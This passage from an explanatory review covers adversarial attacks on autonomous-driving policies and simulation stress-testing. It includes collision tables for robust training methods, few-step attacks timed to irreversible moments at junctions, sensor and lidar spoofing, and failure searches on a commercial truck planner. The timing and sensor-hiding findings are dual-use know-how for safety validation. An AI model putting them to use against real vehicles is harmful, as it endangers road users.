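- PPO, SAC and TD3, which are standard trial-and-error methods;
- SAC-Lag and FNI, which add safety measures but no attacker;
- DARRL, a worst-case training method that He, Huang and Lv published in 2024.

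Each entry in the table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded, then the percentage that ended in a collision, over 200 test runs.

| Method | No attack | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.03 | Limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 / 0 | 41.3 / 58.7 | 3.5 / 96.5 | 1.0 / 99.0 |
| SAC | 100 / 0 | 99.2 / 0.6 | 35.4 / 64.6 | 6.5 / 93.5 |
| TD3 | 74.4 / 22.3 | 57.0 / 34.4 | 3.4 / 45.2 | 5.3 / 76.5 |
| SAC-Lag | 100 / 0 | 98.5 / 1.4 | 16.8 / 83.2 | 4.8 / 92.3 |
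| FNI | 100 / 0 | 90.4 / 9.6 | 50.2 / 49.8 | 7.0 / 93.0 |
| DARRL | 98.5 / 1.5 | 97.4 / 2.5 | 57.2 / 42.8 | 68.2 / 31.8 |
| IGCARL | 100 / 0 | 96.0 / 4.0 | 74.5 / 25.5 | 87.2 / 12.8 |

Four policies that never failed with correct readings crashed in more than 90% of runs at the largest error limit. Training against an attacker clearly helps at that level. IGCARL's success rate was 17 percentage points higher than DARRL's at a limit of 0.03 and 19 points higher at 0.05, which the paper reports as relative gains of 30.1% and 27.9%. The gap at 0.03 is less certain because DARRL's results there had a spread of 23 points. At 0.01, IGCARL did slightly worse than DARRL and had more collisions than plain SAC, though IGCARL's results had a spread of 4 points.

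In the last two columns, both DARRL and IGCARL succeeded more often at a limit of 0.05 than at 0.03. A perfect attacker could never do worse with the larger limit, because it permits every error the smaller one does. If the same policies faced both limits, the attacker at 0.05 must have missed errors more damaging than the ones it used. Separate training for each limit could also explain the result. Either way, the table shows how the policies fared against one learned attacker, and a better one might cause more collisions.

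TD3's results show that a policy can respond steadily to small errors and still collide often. In a separate check on five observations, its acceleration changed less under small errors than that of any other method except IGCARL. Yet it collided in 76.5% of runs at the largest error limit and in 22.3% with no attack.

### A few wrong readings at the right moment

Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, used the same left turn to find out how few false readings an attacker needs. Their attacker decides at each step whether to interfere, and can do so only a limited number of times per run. The attacker observes the traffic, the action the car is about to take, and how many attacks remain.

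This attacker caused collisions in 88–98% of runs against four driving policies while altering an average of only 2.0 to 3.4 steps. An attacker that altered every step, 17 to 23 in all, caused collisions in 79–100% of runs. Without any attack, the policies collided in 0–20% of runs. A third attacker altered nearly every step but chose its target accelerations at random. It caused collisions in 38–49% of runs against three of the policies and about 75% against the fourth.

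The timing of an error matters because some decisions can't be reversed. In the side-street example, a car travelling at 7.2 m/s must start braking at least 8 m before the crossing lane to stop in time. A false reading 40 m earlier does little harm, since later readings can correct it. If the false reading arrives at the 8 m point and the car drives on, it can no longer stop before the lane, even if correct readings follow a moment later.

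Fan and colleagues didn't test three false readings at random moments, so they can't separate the effect of when the errors came from the effect of which errors were chosen. But their results do show that the average error over a trip is a poor measure of danger. A detector that is right 99% of the time may be unsafe if its mistakes tend to come as the car enters a junction, and a test that spreads noise evenly over the trip would probably miss this.

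The policies in this study were in one respect easy to mislead, because their input contained only the current readings. A tracker might reject a sudden change that lasted two or three steps, but a gradual drift, as in the on-ramp tests, would be harder to catch.

### A deleted vehicle is a large error

All these methods assume that real errors are numerically small. The 2025 study gives its limits without units. If the program divides distances by 200 m, the sensing range in Fan and colleagues' study, and speeds by 15 m/s, a limit of 0.05 allows errors of 10 m in distance and 0.75 m/s in speed.

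Some real errors would fit within that limit. In the earlier bus example, the predicted position was off by 6.75 m after three seconds, or 0.034 on this scale. A policy that used predicted positions as input would have trained against errors of that size.

Missing a vehicle would change the policy's input by more than the limit. Suppose the nearest car ahead is 20 m away and the next is 60 m away. If the detector misses the nearer car, the policy's entry for "car ahead" changes from 0.1 to 0.3, which is four times the limit. If there is no second car and the program fills the entry with the maximum range, the change is 0.9, or 18 times the limit. In the merging study by Shi and colleagues, the input included a flag for whether each neighbour existed, and changing that flag from 1 to 0 would be 20 times the limit. The lane-change attacker in the study by He and colleagues couldn't remove a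 vehicle either, because it could change a distance by at most 20%.

Mathematically, a designer could also add to $B(s)$ every version of the scene with one vehicle missing. Under this model, the sensors could report an empty road when a car was there, so a policy prepared for the worst could never pull out, however clear the road appeared. The penalty on changed actions would also work against safety here, because it would push the policy to act the same way whether or not the car was in the list.

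The set therefore has to exclude some deletions. One option is to let the adversary hide a car for at most a few consecutive frames and give the policy a memory, so that it can still account for the car while it is hidden. Another is to allow deletions only where the detector is known to be weak, for example at long range or in glare. Both require measurements of how the detector fails. With such measurements, the designer could also give each failure a probability and use a POMDP, which can allow a very small risk, unlike a worst-case model.

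### Attacks on a vehicle's own sensors

The left-turn attackers alter numbers inside a simulator, whereas an attacker at the roadside would have to cause the error through the car's cameras, lidar or radar. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) cites work from 2018 in which patterns attached to road signs fooled image-recognition software. According to *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, researchers have also misled perception software by manipulating nearby vehicles, and both kinds of physical attack can lead to unsafe decisions. The paper adds that such attacks are expensive to set up, sensitive to the surroundings and often fail in new settings.

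Fooling one detector isn't enough to cause a crash. In a complete system, a map may already list a sign that the camera got wrong, and another sensor may still detect a car that the camera missed. The false reading must also last long enough to get past the tracker and occur while the autonomous vehicle is making a decision it can't reverse. A success rate measured on single images is weak evidence of how often all of this happens on a road.

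Physical attacks also tend to produce errors that small limits exclude. A fooled detector may miss an object, report one that isn't there or mistake one type for another, and falsified radio messages can cause the same errors. An attacker probably could not use a sign or a light to shift the measured positions of six cars by carefully chosen fractions of a metre.

An attacker would probably need access to the car's software to alter its measurements. With deeper access, the attacker could change the driving commands directly, which caused collisions in 94–100% of runs in simulations by Fan and colleagues. An adversary that can only alter measurements within a limit is therefore more useful for representing unknown measurement errors than for modeling a real attacker.

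### Safer driving or only slower driving

According to the survey, training against worst-case errors helps a policy move from simulation to the road by preparing it for unfamiliar conditions. Some results support this. Zhang and colleagues' humanoid robot scored 26% higher with the penalty than without it, even when its readings were correct. Ma and colleagues report that their adversarially trained driving policy had fewer collisions and drove more efficiently than ordinary policies.

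Sceptics can reply that a policy expecting the worst will leave larger gaps and wait longer, and that an engineer could achieve the same by lowering the speed limit. Hesitation is likely if training limits how much a sensing error can change the policy's decision. If a 10 m error could change the probability of pulling out by no more than 10 percentage points, the gap would have to grow by at least 100 m for the policy to go from never pulling out to always pulling out. Within that range, it would sometimes wait when the gap was ample and sometimes pull out when the gap was too short.

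Simple caution doesn't explain the driving results. In He and colleagues' lane-change tests, the robust policy was 4 to 5 m/s faster than the PPO policy at all three traffic densities. In the left-turn study, IGCARL had the lowest average speed of the seven methods without attacks, but at 12.57 m/s it was only about 4% slower than the fastest. That shortens the braking distance by about 8%, far too little to explain why IGCARL's collision rate was 25.5% and SAC-Lag's 83.2% at the middle limit. IGCARL also didn't avoid collisions by refusing to turn, since every run that didn't end in a collision ended in the target lane. It may still have slowed down just before the junction, which an average over the whole run could hide.

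The left-turn study can't show whether the training prevents ordinary collisions. Five of the six other methods already succeeded in at least 98.5% of runs without an attack, which left almost no room for improvement. The researchers also added random errors, but they measured only how much the acceleration changed, not how often the car crashed.

A better test would replay errors recorded from a real detector, including missed vehicles, to one policy trained against an attacker and one trained normally. The researchers would first adjust the normal policy so that both approached the junction at the same speed. If the policy trained against an attacker still had fewer collisions, it would have learned more than caution from its training.

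## Searching for perception errors that make a commercial system crash

A worst-case test allows any error within its limit, however unlikely. A company deciding whether its vehicles are ready for the road also needs to know which errors are likely and how often they would cause a crash. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) describes a search for likely errors that make a driverless truck crash in simulation. The paper doesn't name the truck's driving system, but three of the authors work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company that also supported the research.

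### A false position for the nearest vehicle

The truck's planner samples long paths, chooses one using a hierarchy of rules, then adjusts it for safety and comfort. Warner and colleagues connected the planner to Object Sim, a simulator from Applied Intuition. Their search program could change the planner's input and record what the truck did, but it had no access to the planner's internal workings.

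They report collisions in merges and cut-ins, but their detailed results are for a highway cut-in, in which another vehicle moves into the truck's lane. At each time step, the program added an error to the perceived position of the nearest vehicle. It did not disturb speeds or headings directly, and it never removed a vehicle from the list. The assumed errors are Gaussian with a mean of zero and these standard deviations:

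$$\sigma_x = 0.02x + 1, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625y + 0.2$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the distances to the other vehicle along and across the road. At 50 m, the error along the road has a standard deviation of 2 m.

These numbers are a specification, not measurements of a real sensor. Warner and colleagues argue that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests. That may not hold if the errors persist across readings, because averaging reduces independent noise but not a constant bias.

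### Adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling

With errors drawn at random from this model, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs. The intelligent driver model, used as a simple comparison, crashed in 40.1% of its runs. The researchers then used two methods that learn which errors lead to collisions.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) treats the search as an MDP in which the learning agent produces the sensor errors, and the truck and the traffic are its environment. At each step, the agent's reward is $\log p(a_t)$, the log-probability of the error $a_t$ it adds, so unlikely errors lower its score. If a run ends without a collision, the agent also loses $\alpha + c\,d_{\min}$ points, where $d_{\min}$ is the closest the truck came to another vehicle. With the chosen settings of $\alpha = 5{,}000$ and $c = 1{,}000$, a closest approach of 2 m means a penalty of 7,000 points. The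 agent therefore learns to cause collisions, preferably with likely errors.

Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. DiFS starts with 500 random sequences of perception errors and keeps the 30% that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle. It trains the network on these, uses it to generate new sequences, and repeats the selection, so that the new sequences bring the truck progressively closer to a collision.

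| Method | Test runs | Time | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 26 h 14 min | 0% | None found |
| AST | 300 | 5 h 32 min | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3 h 53 min | 3.1% | $0.518 |

Each learned method also needed 1,000 training runs, but even with these included, neither used more than about $20 of computing time.

The 94.6% reflects the search rather than the truck's reliability, since the collision rate for the same planner ranged from 3% to 100% when Warner and colleagues changed AST's settings. AST's collisions also required far less likely errors than DiFS's, with average log-probabilities of −2,870 and −1,491 respectively. If the sequences were equally long, a typical DiFS sequence would be about $10^{599}$ times as likely as a typical AST sequence.

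Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that AST often returned to the same kind of failure or produced situations in which no driver could have avoided a crash. They reduced the problem by adding knowledge about driving to the reward. In the truck tests, the trained AST agent caused a collision in all 100 runs when the target cut-in distance was 5 m longer and in all 100 when it was 5 m shorter. The attack therefore works in slightly different scenes, but these results don't show that AST can find different kinds of failure.

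### Nine collisions and ten near misses

In 19 of the 300 DiFS runs, the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds. Nine of these runs ended in a collision, and the researchers counted the other ten as near misses.

The researchers classified the nine collisions by how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid them. If a truck closes at speed $\Delta v$ on a vehicle a distance $g$ ahead that is moving steadily, it needs a deceleration of $\Delta v^2/(2g)$. Closing at 10 m/s with 7 m left requires 7.1 m/s², just above the 7 m/s² that the researchers took as the truck's limit. They called four collisions unavoidable because the required braking exceeded this limit. They attributed the other five to the planner because the truck could still have braked in time.

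These labels don't separate perception errors from planning errors. On average, the required braking passed 7 m/s² only 0.23 seconds before impact, whereas the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds much earlier, 2.24 seconds before impact. Earlier braking might therefore have prevented some of the "unavoidable" collisions. In the other five, the planner was acting on false positions, so not braking may have been reasonable.

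### What the fatal error sequences have in common

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises many long sequences as combinations of a few patterns. For example, the position error might grow from 1 to 2 to 3 m in one run and from 2 to 4 to 6 m in another. The pattern (1, 2, 3) then describes both runs, multiplied by 1 for the first and by 2 for the second.

Warner and colleagues applied PCA to 300 AST collisions. In a table $D$ with one error sequence per row, they subtract the average sequence $\mu$ and find the $k$ patterns $V_k$ along which the rows vary most. They can then compress the table and approximately rebuild it:

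$$D^* = DV_k, \qquad \hat D = D^*V_k^\top + \mu$$

They sorted the patterns into three groups and rebuilt a typical error sequence for each, which they call an "eigenfailure". Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tested. The patterns were strongest just before the collision, which suggests that errors mattered most at that point. However, the first three components explained only 40% of the variance, so much of the detail is lost.

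Errors along the road varied more between collisions than sideways errors did, and the researchers conclude that they matter more. But the sideways errors could matter more because they followed a consistent pattern, and an error that a crash depends on will look similar in every crash. AST also added rightward errors that weren't needed for a collision, so some of what PCA finds reflects the search method. Adding errors in one direction at a time would show which direction matters more.

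### Why random sampling takes too long

No collisions in 2,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 670. Estimating a much smaller rate takes far more runs. If the true probability of a crash is $\mu$, the relative standard error after $N$ independent runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{N\mu}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N\mu}}$$

A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 crashes. If one run in a million ends in a crash, that takes about 100 million runs. At the truck simulation's pace of 47 seconds per run, they would take 150 years on one machine. Spreading them over many machines would cost about $1.6 million, which a large company could afford once, but probably not for every scenario and software update. The lunar lander simulated in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) is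 a much simpler system, but estimating its failure probability of $5.6 \times 10^{-7}$ still took 2 billion runs and 520 days of sampling time.

### Sampling dangerous errors more often

Importance sampling estimates the same probability from fewer runs by making dangerous errors common in the simulation and correcting for this afterwards. Let $p(x)$ be the true probability of an error sequence $x$, and let $F(x)$ be 1 if it causes a crash and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by the probability $q(x)$ with which the simulation produces the sequence gives

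$$\mu = \sum_x p(x)F(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x)$$

The last sum is an average over sequences drawn from $q$, so $N$ such runs give the estimate

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)F(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

For example, suppose one cut-in in 100,000 involves a long series of errors in the same direction, and 10% of these end in a crash, so the true crash probability is one in a million. If the simulation produces such a series in half its runs, each crash has a weight of $0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002$. About 95 of 1,900 runs then end in a crash, and the estimate is $95 \times 0.00002/1{,}900$, or one in a million. Its relative standard error is 10%, the same as for 100 million ordinary runs.

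The estimate is correct on average only if $q$ can produce every sequence that could cause a crash on the road (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*). If missed detections cause crashes just as often as the series of errors, but the simulation never produces a missed detection, the estimate will be half the true value and its calculated standard error will still be only 10%. A method that keeps finding the same failure is therefore a poor basis for $q$. Even methods that find several kinds of failure can get their proportions wrong. In an intersection test in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a common sampling method produced too few failures of two kinds and too many of a rarer kind.

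Long sequences make the weights unstable, because each weight is a product of one ratio per time step. Over 100 steps, a ratio of 1.1 at each step gives a weight of nearly 14,000, while a ratio of 0.9 gives 0.00003. A few runs can then dominate the estimate. Testers can instead divide the rare event into stages, each a closer approach than the last. With six stages, each with a 10% chance of leading to the next, the event has a probability of one in a million. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that industry testers already use similar methods but find them difficult when a scenario has many variables.

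Warner and colleagues show that the truck can crash under their error model. Despite their paper's title, they don't report a weighted estimate of how often it would crash.

### Models of what a detector gets wrong

The weights are only as accurate as $p$, the assumed probability of each error. A perception error model estimates $p$ by comparing a perception system's output with ground-truth labels. In a simulator, the model takes the true list of road users and returns a list with realistic errors, so the simulator doesn't need to simulate the sensors.

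Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, ran the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, on 1,000 recorded scenes from the nuScenes dataset. They matched its detections to the labelled objects, then divided the area around the car into zones by distance and direction, with four levels of visibility in each. For each zone and visibility level, they estimated the typical position error, the probability that a detected object stays detected, and the probability that a missed object is found again.

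How long a miss lasts depends on the probability of detecting the object again in the next frame. Suppose two detectors run at ten frames a second and each misses a car in 10% of frames. If the first detector's misses are independent from frame to frame, about one in a billion of them lasts a full second. If the second detector has an 80% chance of missing the car again in the frame after a miss, about 13% of its misses last that long.

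In simulated car-following tests, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues found that the length of these gaps affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection (*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2020). In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), hiding the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of highway runs. The truck tests never hid a vehicle, so they could not reveal failures of this kind.

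Position errors can matter even when detection is reliable. Apollo's simulated car came within 1 m of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs with the error model for a single front camera, but never with the lidar model. The camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar did, but its position errors were too large for the planner to predict the collision.

In the 2023 model, missed detections persist from frame to frame, but the random part of the position error is drawn independently in each frame. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) reviews models that predict each error from the previous one. The chance that ten readings in a row all overstate a gap by at least one standard deviation is almost zero if the errors are independent, but about 16% if the error stays constant. Some of the sequences that AST scores as almost impossible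 could therefore be fairly common with a real sensor.

### The same planner with five error models

*Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020) measures how much the choice of error model matters. The researchers ran a planner on the output of real perception software and identified the recorded scenes in which the planner's three-second path led to a collision. They then replaced the software with each of five error models. The table gives results per 100 collisions that occurred with the real software. Its totals are calculated from the published recall and overlap.

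| Error model | Of those 100 collisions, reproduced | Total collisions with the model |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 58 | 68 |
| Gaussian noise and random misses | 93 | 261 |
| Mixture of Gaussians and random misses | 94 | 365 |
| Errors that depend on each road user's state | 64 | 74 |
| Errors that depend on the whole scene, including occlusion | 74 | 88 |

Simulating perfect perception understated the number of collisions by about a third, while simple Gaussian noise overstated it by a factor of 2.6. Adding noise to a simulator can therefore make its collision count less accurate. The most detailed model came closest but still missed a quarter of the collisions.

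A model can also be accurate on average but omit the rare errors that matter most. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) tested a planner with three real detectors, and the planner's paths led to collisions in 3.2–3.4% of scenes. With the most typical errors from their perception error model, the rate was 3.4–3.6%. With the most harmful errors that were still plausible under the model, it rose to as much as 6.3%.

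### From a simulated crash to a risk on the road

To estimate road risk, an engineer must combine the crash probability in each scenario with how often the scenario occurs:

$$\text{crashes per km} = \sum_k \lambda_k\,\mu_k$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the number of times per kilometre that the truck meets scenario $k$, and $\mu_k$ is the probability that it then crashes. If a truck meets one such cut-in every 100 km and crashes in one in a million, cut-ins cause one crash per 100 million km. The truck study gives neither number, and a search of cut-ins gives no information about pedestrians or stopped vehicles. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) also use a failure probability per scenario in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. They conclude that neither testing selected scenarios nor counting miles is always better.

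The crash probability also depends on the traffic model, just as the other cars' reactions changed the collision rate in the highway and parking tests. The truck would look more dangerous than it is if simulated drivers never made room for it, and the test would miss its failures if they always did.

Failures found in simulation sometimes carry over to real vehicles. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports test-track runs of two scenarios in which a car had failed in simulation. Five of the eight runs were unsafe, including one collision. But in a scenario that was safe in simulation, the car's closest approach was 5.85 m in simulation and only 1.94 m on the track.

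Warner and colleagues have not tested their results on a real truck. They could feed the nine DiFS error sequences to a truck's planner on a test track, with a soft dummy as the other vehicle. This would check how accurately the simulation models the truck and its braking, but not whether the truck's sensors ever make such errors. For that, they would have to look for similar sequences in labelled recordings from those sensors.
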